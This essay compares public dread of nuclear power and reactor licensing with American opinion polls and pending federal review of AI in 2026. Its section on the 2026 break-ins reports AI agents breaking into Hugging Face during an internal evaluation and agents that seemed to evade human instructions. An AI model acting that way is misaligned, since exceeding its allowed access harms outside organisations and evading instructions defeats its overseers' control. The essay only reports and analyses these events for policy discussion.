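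Fischhoff and two colleagues tried to make dread part of an official measure of risk. They proposed scoring each energy source on deaths among the public, deaths among workers, illness, dread and unfamiliarity, multiplying each score by a weight and adding up the results. As an invented example, suppose one source scores 10 for deaths and 90 for dread, and another scores 60 and 20. If deaths have a weight of 0.8 and dread 0.2, the totals are 26 and 52, and the second source ranks as riskier. If the weights are 0.4 and 0.6, the totals are 58 and 36, and the first ranks as riskier. The researchers acknowledged that choosing the definition of risk is a political act and that scientists have no special authority over it.

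### Nuclear power without its name

If people dread nuclear power itself, they should judge the same risk less harshly when they do not know its source. Abdulla, Vaishnav and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Limits to deployment of nuclear power for decarbonization*, using an experiment with 1,226 Americans designed to separate opposition based on dread from opposition with other causes. According to Pacific Standard's *A Majority of Americans Oppose Nuclear Power*, participants supported nuclear power more when they saw only its calculated risks and did not know the source was nuclear.

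The researchers were interested in climate change. Reactors produce about a fifth of American electricity without burning fossil fuel, and UC San Diego's *Public's Dread of Nuclear Power Limits Its Use* explains that dread may lead people to want less nuclear power than they otherwise would. It traces the dread partly to the association between radiation and cancer, which the fallout debate did much to publicise.

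The experiment is good evidence that the name matters, and better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers controlled what people saw. But the difference may not be entirely due to dread. Someone who remembers the AEC's assurances about fallout may doubt a small number from the nuclear industry more than the same number from elsewhere, which would be distrust rather than a visceral reaction. By 2019 the name also reminded people of Chernobyl and Fukushima, so an experiment that year cannot separate the influence of bomb tests from that of reactor accidents.

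### Whether AI has the same profile

*Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (Rafe, Baitullah and Das, 2026) treats AI as a typical case of a new technology that people feel unable to control. The paper takes this premise from earlier research and does not test it with its own data. If the premise is right, AI would lie near nuclear power on Slovic's map. A large survey from the same year allows a rough check, although none of its questions uses one of Slovic's scales.

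Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,397 American adults by telephone from 19 to 23 March 2026, with a margin of error of 3.3 points. Eighty percent were very or somewhat concerned about AI, and 35 percent were very or somewhat excited. Fifty-five percent thought it would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from 44 percent in April 2025.

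AI is much more familiar than nuclear power was. Few people have ever operated a reactor, but 51 percent of respondents had used AI tools to research something, and only 27 percent volunteered that they had never used them. Still, 51 percent said that AI was developing faster than they had expected, and a little over half felt they knew just some or hardly anything about it.

Among people who said they knew a great deal about AI, 50 percent were very concerned about it, compared with 31 percent of those who said they knew hardly anything. Each group contained only a few hundred people, but the gap is probably too large to be due to chance. Those who said they knew a great deal were also the most likely to be very excited, so they seem to have had stronger opinions in both directions. These figures do not support the nuclear industry's hope in 1965 that "familiarity breeds confidence."

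Quinnipiac asked people to suppose that an AI tool had been proven more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. Given that, 81 percent wanted both, 14 percent wanted only the human and 3 percent wanted only the AI. One of Quinnipiac's academic advisers read this as a lack of trust in AI, but a patient could sensibly think that two readers would catch more than one, and the question didn't rule this out. The 14 percent who wanted only the less accurate human reader are clearer evidence of distrust, but they are a small minority. A stronger sign that people want a human in charge is that 80 percent would be unwilling to work for an AI program that assigned their tasks and schedules.

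The perceived risk of nuclear power was most closely tied to the chance of death and of mass disaster, and the evidence on AI is weakest for these traits. Quinnipiac's published findings do not cover whether people think AI might kill large numbers of them or escape human control. The closest question was about the military using AI to select targets, which 51 percent opposed and 36 percent supported. A person could object to this deliberate killing in war on moral grounds without expecting any accident.

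The academic literature had much the same gap. In *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) reviewed 251 studies of attitudes to AI published between 2011 and 2025, and were surprised to find artificial general intelligence almost absent from the empirical ones. Much of the discussion of catastrophe is about this kind of AI, which could match people across most intellectual tasks. In the studies they reviewed, researchers had asked in detail about hospitals, schools, policing and self-driving cars, but hardly at all about the disasters that would make AI resemble nuclear power. The search ended in March 2025 and may have missed work that used other terms.

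### Jobs, power bills and catastrophe

Much of the concern that surveys record is about work. In the Quinnipiac poll, 70 percent expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 56 percent a year earlier, and only 7 percent expected more jobs. The youngest adults were the most likely to expect fewer jobs, at 81 percent.

People were far less worried about their own jobs. More than 70 percent of both white-collar and blue-collar workers expected fewer opportunities in general, but only 30 percent of workers were concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete, and only 10 percent were very concerned. Most workers seem to think the losses will fall on somebody else. Similarly, in the fallout polls, far more people called fallout a real danger than said such fears had affected their own lives. The share of workers concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete has grown, however, from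 21 percent in April 2025 to 30 percent.

Losing a job is a serious harm, but it is not a dreaded hazard in Slovic's sense. It does not kill, it affects one person or one firm at a time, and everybody understands it. If most people who say AI concerns them are thinking of jobs, AI may belong closer on the map to other economic changes than to a reactor accident. A minority could still dread a catastrophe, and a single question about "concern" would not distinguish the two worries.

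Local opposition to AI is also about ordinary concerns. Sixty-five percent of Quinnipiac's respondents opposed an AI data center in their community and 24 percent supported one. Pollsters gave the opponents a list of three reasons, and 72 percent chose electricity costs, 64 percent water use and 41 percent noise. So about 47 percent of all adults opposed a local data center at least partly because of electricity costs. The list had no item about AI itself, so opponents could choose only from the reasons offered, much as the opponents of Bodega Bay had to. The reasons they chose, like the late-1960s complaints about warm water from reactors, had little to do with dread.

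### Trust and the people behind the averages

Trust was not among Slovic's nine scales, but research on AI mentions it often. Biały and colleagues counted the words for attitudes in 251 studies and found that "trust" appeared more than a hundred times per paper on average, far more than any other, although only about a tenth of the papers were specifically about it. Their method accounts for part of this. One of their four searches required the word, and a paper gained a point for relevance if its title contained both "public" and "trust". A few papers that repeated the word constantly could also have raised the average. Even allowing for this, researchers evidently think about AI more in terms of trust than of dread.

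People's trust in AI depends on where it is used. Biały and colleagues find more support where AI assists human judgement, as in medical diagnosis, and more suspicion where it replaces judgement or threatens civil liberties. They suggest that people may trust a diagnostic tool partly because they trust the health system that uses it. Quinnipiac's results are consistent with this. In health care, 45 percent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good and 43 percent expected more good than harm, compared with 64 and 27 percent in education.

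The Quinnipiac University Poll also found that 76 percent trust information from AI only some of the time or hardly ever. That is mostly a judgement about accuracy, and a cautious user who checks the answers might well say the same. Another result is closer to the complaint against the AEC: 76 percent thought that businesses were not open enough about how they use AI, against 12 percent who thought they were. But people in the 1950s suspected the AEC of hiding what it knew about a danger. The question about businesses measures a broader unease, since a company can keep its use of AI quiet without hiding any danger.

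Averages hide differences between people in this field too. Rafe and colleagues analysed the answers of 5,255 American adults to nine questions about AI in a Pew Research Center survey. They used latent class analysis, which assumes that a population consists of a few hidden groups, each with its own typical pattern of answers, and estimates the size of each group from people's answers. They settled on four groups, which they named "Concerned Pragmatists" (42.8 percent), "Extreme Alarm" (29.1 percent), "Moderate Skeptics" (17.5 percent) and "AI Ambivalent" (10.6 percent). "Extreme Alarm" is a strong label for a pattern of survey answers.

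Rafe and colleagues also found that the more concerned people were about AI, the more serious they thought speeding, drunk driving and other dangers on local roads were. AI has little to do with most of these. Rafe and colleagues think the result supports Douglas and Wildavsky's theory that people's fears follow from their general outlook. It could also be partly because some people choose strong answers on any scale, a problem Slovic's group had noticed. Either way, some of the alarm about AI in polls probably comes from people who would report alarm about most things, and a poll that asks only about AI cannot show how many such people there are.

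## Whether public concern about AI produces review before release

Americans disagree about how dangerous AI is, but few oppose testing it. In polls from 2025 and 2026, majorities as large as 89 percent supported some kind of independent or official review, but in early December 2026 no federal law required anyone to examine an AI system before its release. There was a similar gap in the fallout polls, where many more people thought fallout was dangerous than wanted nuclear tests to stop.

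### What easy agreement is worth

Gallup ran a national survey in 2025 with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank focused on American technological competitiveness. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80 percent of adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9 percent preferred speed with fewer rules. Gallup did not ask which rules people had in mind, and the word "maintain" made the cautious answer sound like keeping things as they were, although no federal licence for AI existed. Respondents could choose more than one suitable tester for AI systems before release, and 72 percent chose independent experts, 48 percent the government and 37 percent the companies themselves.

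The polling company Verasight got the highest figures, in a self-funded survey of 1,690 adults on 18 and 19 June 2026. *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports that 89 percent supported independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment, and 80 percent would let the federal government block a system "found to pose a risk". That wording assumes someone has already decided how much risk is too much, which is the hard part.

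Supporters and opponents of independent review add up to 100 percent, so respondents evidently could not answer "not sure". Verasight did allow a similar answer when it asked whether they trusted the government or the AI company Anthropic more to determine whether a model was safe, and 56 percent said they were not familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion. At least 45 percent of the sample must therefore have supported independent review without having an opinion on which of the two they trusted more. People who cannot judge a model themselves have good reason to want an expert to do it, but their support for review does not show whom they would want as the reviewer, and Congress would have to choose one.

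The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that polls on AI regulation, asked 1,007 likely voters about the same issue in several ways on 10 and 11 June. It surveyed them through web panels whose members volunteer to take surveys. It reported a margin of error of 4.2 points, which strictly applies only to a random sample. The wording and results in the table come from the institute's *AI Toplines* (2026).

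| What respondents considered | For review or rules | Against, or for the alternative | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government testing for national security risks, with arguments on both sides | 59% | 23% | 18% |
| A formal safety review before release, with arguments on both sides | 65% | 19% | 15% |
| Required review or voluntary review | 65% | 22% | 14% |
| A formal review, after a comparison with new drugs, or "light-touch" oversight | 68% | 20% | 12% |
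| A bill requiring safety tests before release, with arguments on both sides | 71% | 13% | 16% |
| Guardrails against extreme risks or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |

Even the lowest figure is a clear majority, and respondents had usually just read an argument against the proposal, so this is better evidence than Verasight's 89 percent. The highest figure is less impressive because the alternative was to leave AI systems unregulated and hold only their users responsible for illegal activity.

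The AI Policy Institute also asked about a temporary ban on building systems more powerful than today's. When the alternative was no regulation, 63 percent chose the ban, but only 21 percent did when the alternative was mandatory safety measures. The institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) interprets the first result as a refusal to leave AI unregulated, which seems right.

Statements presented without a counter-argument drew the most agreement. Eighty-four percent agreed with a statement that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI and that Congress should make sure somebody addresses it, though some of them presumably accepted only one of the two claims. Eighty-two percent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. That is about four times the share who preferred a ban to guardrails, although the ban is a similar proposal.

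Graham's rule of thumb for foreign policy was that even a popular president finds it hard to defy a majority of 60 percent or more. President Trump, whose approval in the institute's sample was 40 percent, has kept review voluntary against the wishes of a 65 percent majority. The rule may not apply to domestic regulation, or many of these voters may not care enough about review to change their vote.

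Two-thirds of the 2,064 adults in a May 2026 CBS/YouGov poll also doubted that government policy would ensure that people use AI appropriately, according to CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026). AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64 percent of 2,140 adults surveyed in late September thought AI was developing too quickly. Thirty-nine percent trusted neither party to handle it, while 23 percent favoured the Democrats and 21 percent the Republicans. A party has less reason to act on an issue that gives it no advantage over its rival.

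### Jobs, children and extinction

Some advocates have tried to find out which worries would lead people to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk (a threat to human survival).

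Each person answered 15 questions, each showing four randomly chosen messages, and picked the most and least compelling of the four. This method, maximum difference scaling, prevents people from rating everything as important. Each person saw a given message about 3.3 times on average (60 ÷ 18), and the whole sample saw it about 3,500 times.

Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk scored lowest overall and ranked last or second-to-last in most groups. People aged 18 to 24 ranked them slightly higher, in fourth place.

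These scores are relative, so one theme would have come first even if nobody had intended to do anything. Jobs came first, but that may mean little in practice, because people in the researchers' focus groups cared about work but rarely connected their own risk with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Three messages per theme is also a small number, and one unpopular line lowered the score for mental health. The researchers had argued in advance that warnings of extinction fail, but they belong to the community that worries most about extinction, so they had no obvious reason to want that result.

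The result fits the history of fallout fairly well. Strontium-90 came from weapons that could destroy cities, but parents mailed in their children's teeth for testing because it was in the milk.

The test took place before AI agents broke into other organisations' computers in 2026, and worry about catastrophe may have grown since. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reports that 73 percent of the 1,202 adults in a late September 2026 Quinnipiac poll were concerned that future systems could threaten humanity's existence. Being concerned doesn't necessarily mean seeing a high risk, however. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that in an autumn poll for ABC News and the Washington Post, 33 percent saw a high risk of extinction, while 73 percent saw a high risk of AI hacking secure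 computers and 65 percent of many jobs being lost.

Trippenbach and colleagues also argue that elites and institutions decide policy on issues the public ranks low, as it ranked AI in their 2025 surveys. By the midterm elections of November 2026, AI ranked much higher. A briefing from the law firm Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), cites an exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.

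The question combined AI and data centers, so a voter angry about electricity bills and a voter afraid of losing control of AI could have given the same answer. The more specific evidence is about data centers. Voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict them, and CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that big majorities opposed having one in their own community. As in Queens in 1963, people acted most readily against something a company wanted to build nearby.

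### The review that existed in December 2026

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department's standards agency, tests advanced models for risks such as cyberattacks and bioweapons. By June 2026 it had agreements with several major companies. CAISI exists by executive action, so a later president could close it.

On 2 June Trump ordered agencies to draw up a framework under which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* notes that the order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits.

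On 29 September Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a voluntary accord covering internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The administration then set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, which told the companies in October to report incidents (Stan 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

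On 3 December, the task force and the companies agreed on deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. The companies "will aim to" have a board committee review compliance by 31 January as well.

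Only the government's own testing is close to anticipatory review, because officials examine the model before its release. The accord's auditors are not officials, and the companies hire them. But a company can decline the government's testing, while an applicant for a reactor permit could not decline review.

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in passing in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a law requiring approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. That is hard to reconcile with the June order. Companies may be waiting for informal approval, but they have no legal duty to do so.

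Congress had several bills before it that would go further. The table draws on MeriTalk, Hashim and colleagues, and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

| Bill | Sponsors | Who would examine the system | What the government could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act, July | Lieu (D), Moran (R) | Nobody before release | Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident |
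| American AI Security Act, November | Gottheimer (D), Lawler (R) | The National Security Agency | Make release generally depend on the agency's recommendations |
| FRONTIER Act, revised version | Trahan (D) | Independent verification organisations | Block dangerous models |
| MONITOR Act | Schiff (D) | Independent verification organisations | Refuse approval for release |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Beyer (D), Jacobs (D), Maloy (R) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Block release, and limit how fast capabilities grow |

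The American AI Security Act gives the agency 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30 more. If the government misses its deadline, it loses the power to object and the company may release the model. Under the reactor rules, by contrast, a slow review delayed the plant, which gave companies a reason to supply information quickly and Congress a reason to complain about delay. The SAFE AI Act has a different weakness, since most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

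### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI. The attack began during an internal OpenAI evaluation and involved an unreleased model. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026) reports that other leading developers have disclosed cyberattacks by agents that seemed to evade human instructions. It also reports that the AI Incident Database had recorded more than 260 cases in 2026 of AI systems causing or nearly causing harm, though these cover many kinds of harm.

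Governments can therefore no longer begin reviewing AI before it has had an accident. If Congress requires review now, it will do so after real failures, though the law could still be meant to prevent worse events that have not happened, such as an AI-assisted biological attack.

Reactor reviewers also had failures to learn from. The partial meltdown in Idaho happened at the AEC's own test station, while the Windscale fire contaminated other people's farms. The break-in at Hugging Face was more like Windscale in that respect, because Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's test.

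The break-in also involved an unreleased model in its developer's own test, which suggests that review before release may come too late. Of the bills in the table, the SAFE AI Act addresses this most directly, because it would have evaluators test models before companies used them internally.

The Kill Switch Act probably would not have applied to the Hugging Face breach, although Lieu and Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach. The bill covers only systems that companies offer to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. A covered system must also have earned its operator at least $500 million in the previous year, so a new system would be exempt in its first months.

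### What moved each step

The June order came before OpenAI's disclosure of the break-in, so the break-in cannot have caused it. Officials had expressed concern about the national security risks of releasing the most advanced models without review. In April, Anthropic had restricted a model that could find and exploit weaknesses in widely used software to a vetted group of partners. Public opinion may have made the order easier to issue, but the stated concern was technical and military. The order is the step on AI that most resembles the AEC's creation of a reactor safety committee in 1947.

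The Kill Switch Act followed an incident by only two days, too soon for a change in public opinion to have prompted it. Its sponsors must have known, though, that voters would probably approve.

The causes of the September accord are harder to separate. Claims Journal attributes the pressure on Trump to the security breaches, which had also led Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to promise to slow development of the most advanced models. The companies had an interest in the accord, since they accepted voluntary measures in place of new federal rules. Review would have been compulsory if public opinion had decided the accord's form. But public concern probably helps to explain why Trump wanted an agreement at all, since he had called warnings about AI a "hoax" and held the signing five weeks before an election in which candidates of both parties were running against AI expansion.

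The case that public opinion had an influence is strongest for the bills that followed the election. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that voters appear to have given lawmakers a mandate to deal with AI. Nat Purser, who works for an institute that supports compulsory audits, told the Associated Press that she was more optimistic about federal regulation than a year earlier, partly because the public was more engaged. As an advocate, she has reason to encourage supporters. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's October poll, in which 61 percent of Republican voters in Georgia wanted more federal regulation, gives her view some support.

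But none of these bills had become law by early December. Different parties will control the White House and Congress in January, and AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports no clear consensus on what a final law should contain.

Laboratory staff are the hardest group to assess. Senators Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons have a bill to protect employees who report safety risks, and its supporters argue that employees are often the only people with direct knowledge of a problem. The ACRS was in a similar position in 1956, when its warning about the Lake Erie reactor had little effect until a senator with power over the AEC learned of it.

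### Reactors and AI compared

Reactor review began before the alarm over fallout, but most Americans were worried about AI before there was any federal licence for it. The order of events alone therefore cannot rule out public fear as a cause of a future AI law.

The nuclear and AI industries also began from different legal positions. The reactor licence let private companies into a new business, whereas AI companies already operate without a licence and would lose that freedom under a licensing law. AI companies therefore have more reason to resist, and a public that wants review would have to overcome that resistance.

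Radiation could also be measured. Officials and their critics could both count strontium-90 in milk or teeth, even while they disagreed about its effects. There is no agreed unit for the danger of an AI system. The Kill Switch Act instead covers systems that needed more than $100 million of computing to train.

Like the training-cost threshold for AI, the AEC's hundred-gram cut-off for reactor licences was a proxy for danger, but a gram is a fixed amount, whereas the cost of training a system can change. If the price of computing halved, a system that costs $150 million to train would cost $75 million and fall below the threshold without being any less capable.

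The contrast is weaker for accidents. Reactor reviewers had no agreed figure for the chance of an accident either, and they relied on judgement. The lack of a unit therefore does not make AI review impossible, but it makes it harder for outsiders to show that a reviewer was wrong.

The Joint Committee handled reactors, but AI bills go to many committees. The House sent the Kill Switch Act to Homeland Security and the American AI Security Act to Energy and Commerce and to Intelligence. According to Lau and colleagues, some incoming House committee leaders have lobbied against a special AI panel to protect their own jurisdictions. Senator Chris Van Hollen, who backed a joint committee on AI, lost the Democratic leadership election to Chuck Schumer, who has not taken a position on the proposal.

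Having a single committee in charge gave Clinton Anderson the means to change the law about a year after the Lake Erie permit. The arrangement was not always good for safety, since the Joint Committee had itself pressed the AEC to license quickly. A member of Congress who learned of a hidden warning about an AI model today could hold a hearing, but might have to persuade several chairmen before a bill could advance.

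The closest similarity is that the developer helps judge its own safety. Walter Selove's objection to letting the AEC judge its own weapons tests also applies to an AI company that chooses its auditor. Many Americans seem to accept this objection. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74 percent did not trust the leaders of AI companies. In Verasight's sample, 43 percent thought the industry's proposals for regulation mainly benefited the companies, while 9 percent thought they mainly protected the public.

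The AEC was a public agency, however, so Congress could order it to publish its advisers' reports, and did in 1957. Congress would need to pass a new law to require the same of a private auditor. If the auditors' findings go only to company boards, the public will know about as little as the people of Michigan did before Anderson spoke to their governor.

### Whether the comparison misleads

Trippenbach and colleagues give a reason to distrust nuclear analogies. They argue that campaigners against nuclear weapons could appeal to experience, because people had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War, whereas extinction by AI has no such precedent. On this view, how quickly Bravo alarmed the world is a poor guide to how people will respond to warnings about AI. The argument is persuasive for weapons and fallout but less persuasive for reactors,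 since nobody had experienced a disaster at a nuclear power station either, and most Americans were not afraid of one.

A second objection is that a reactor stays in one place, does one job, and has one basic kind of worst accident. An inspector can approve its containment building once and expect it to change little. An AI system can be used by millions of people for different purposes, and its developer can change it after release. The American AI Security Act therefore requires another review after a substantial modification, but somebody would have to decide which changes count as substantial.

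The history is more useful for showing how public concern affects official decisions. Fear of fallout was widespread, but it rarely affected a particular reactor until people had a site to object to or a suppressed report to reveal. AI already has such sites in its data centers, and opposition to them has produced more binding votes than demand for safety testing has. If that pattern holds, local campaigns could delay data centers without anyone examining the models that run in them.

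In the first week of December a group called Irreplaceable launched a seven-figure campaign to halt all frontier AI development, based on the nuclear freeze campaign of the 1980s. That movement was about weapons rather than reactors, and it asked governments to stop rather than to inspect. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 21 percent of voters preferred a temporary ban on more powerful AI systems, while 66 percent preferred mandatory safeguards, which are closer to the rules for reactors.
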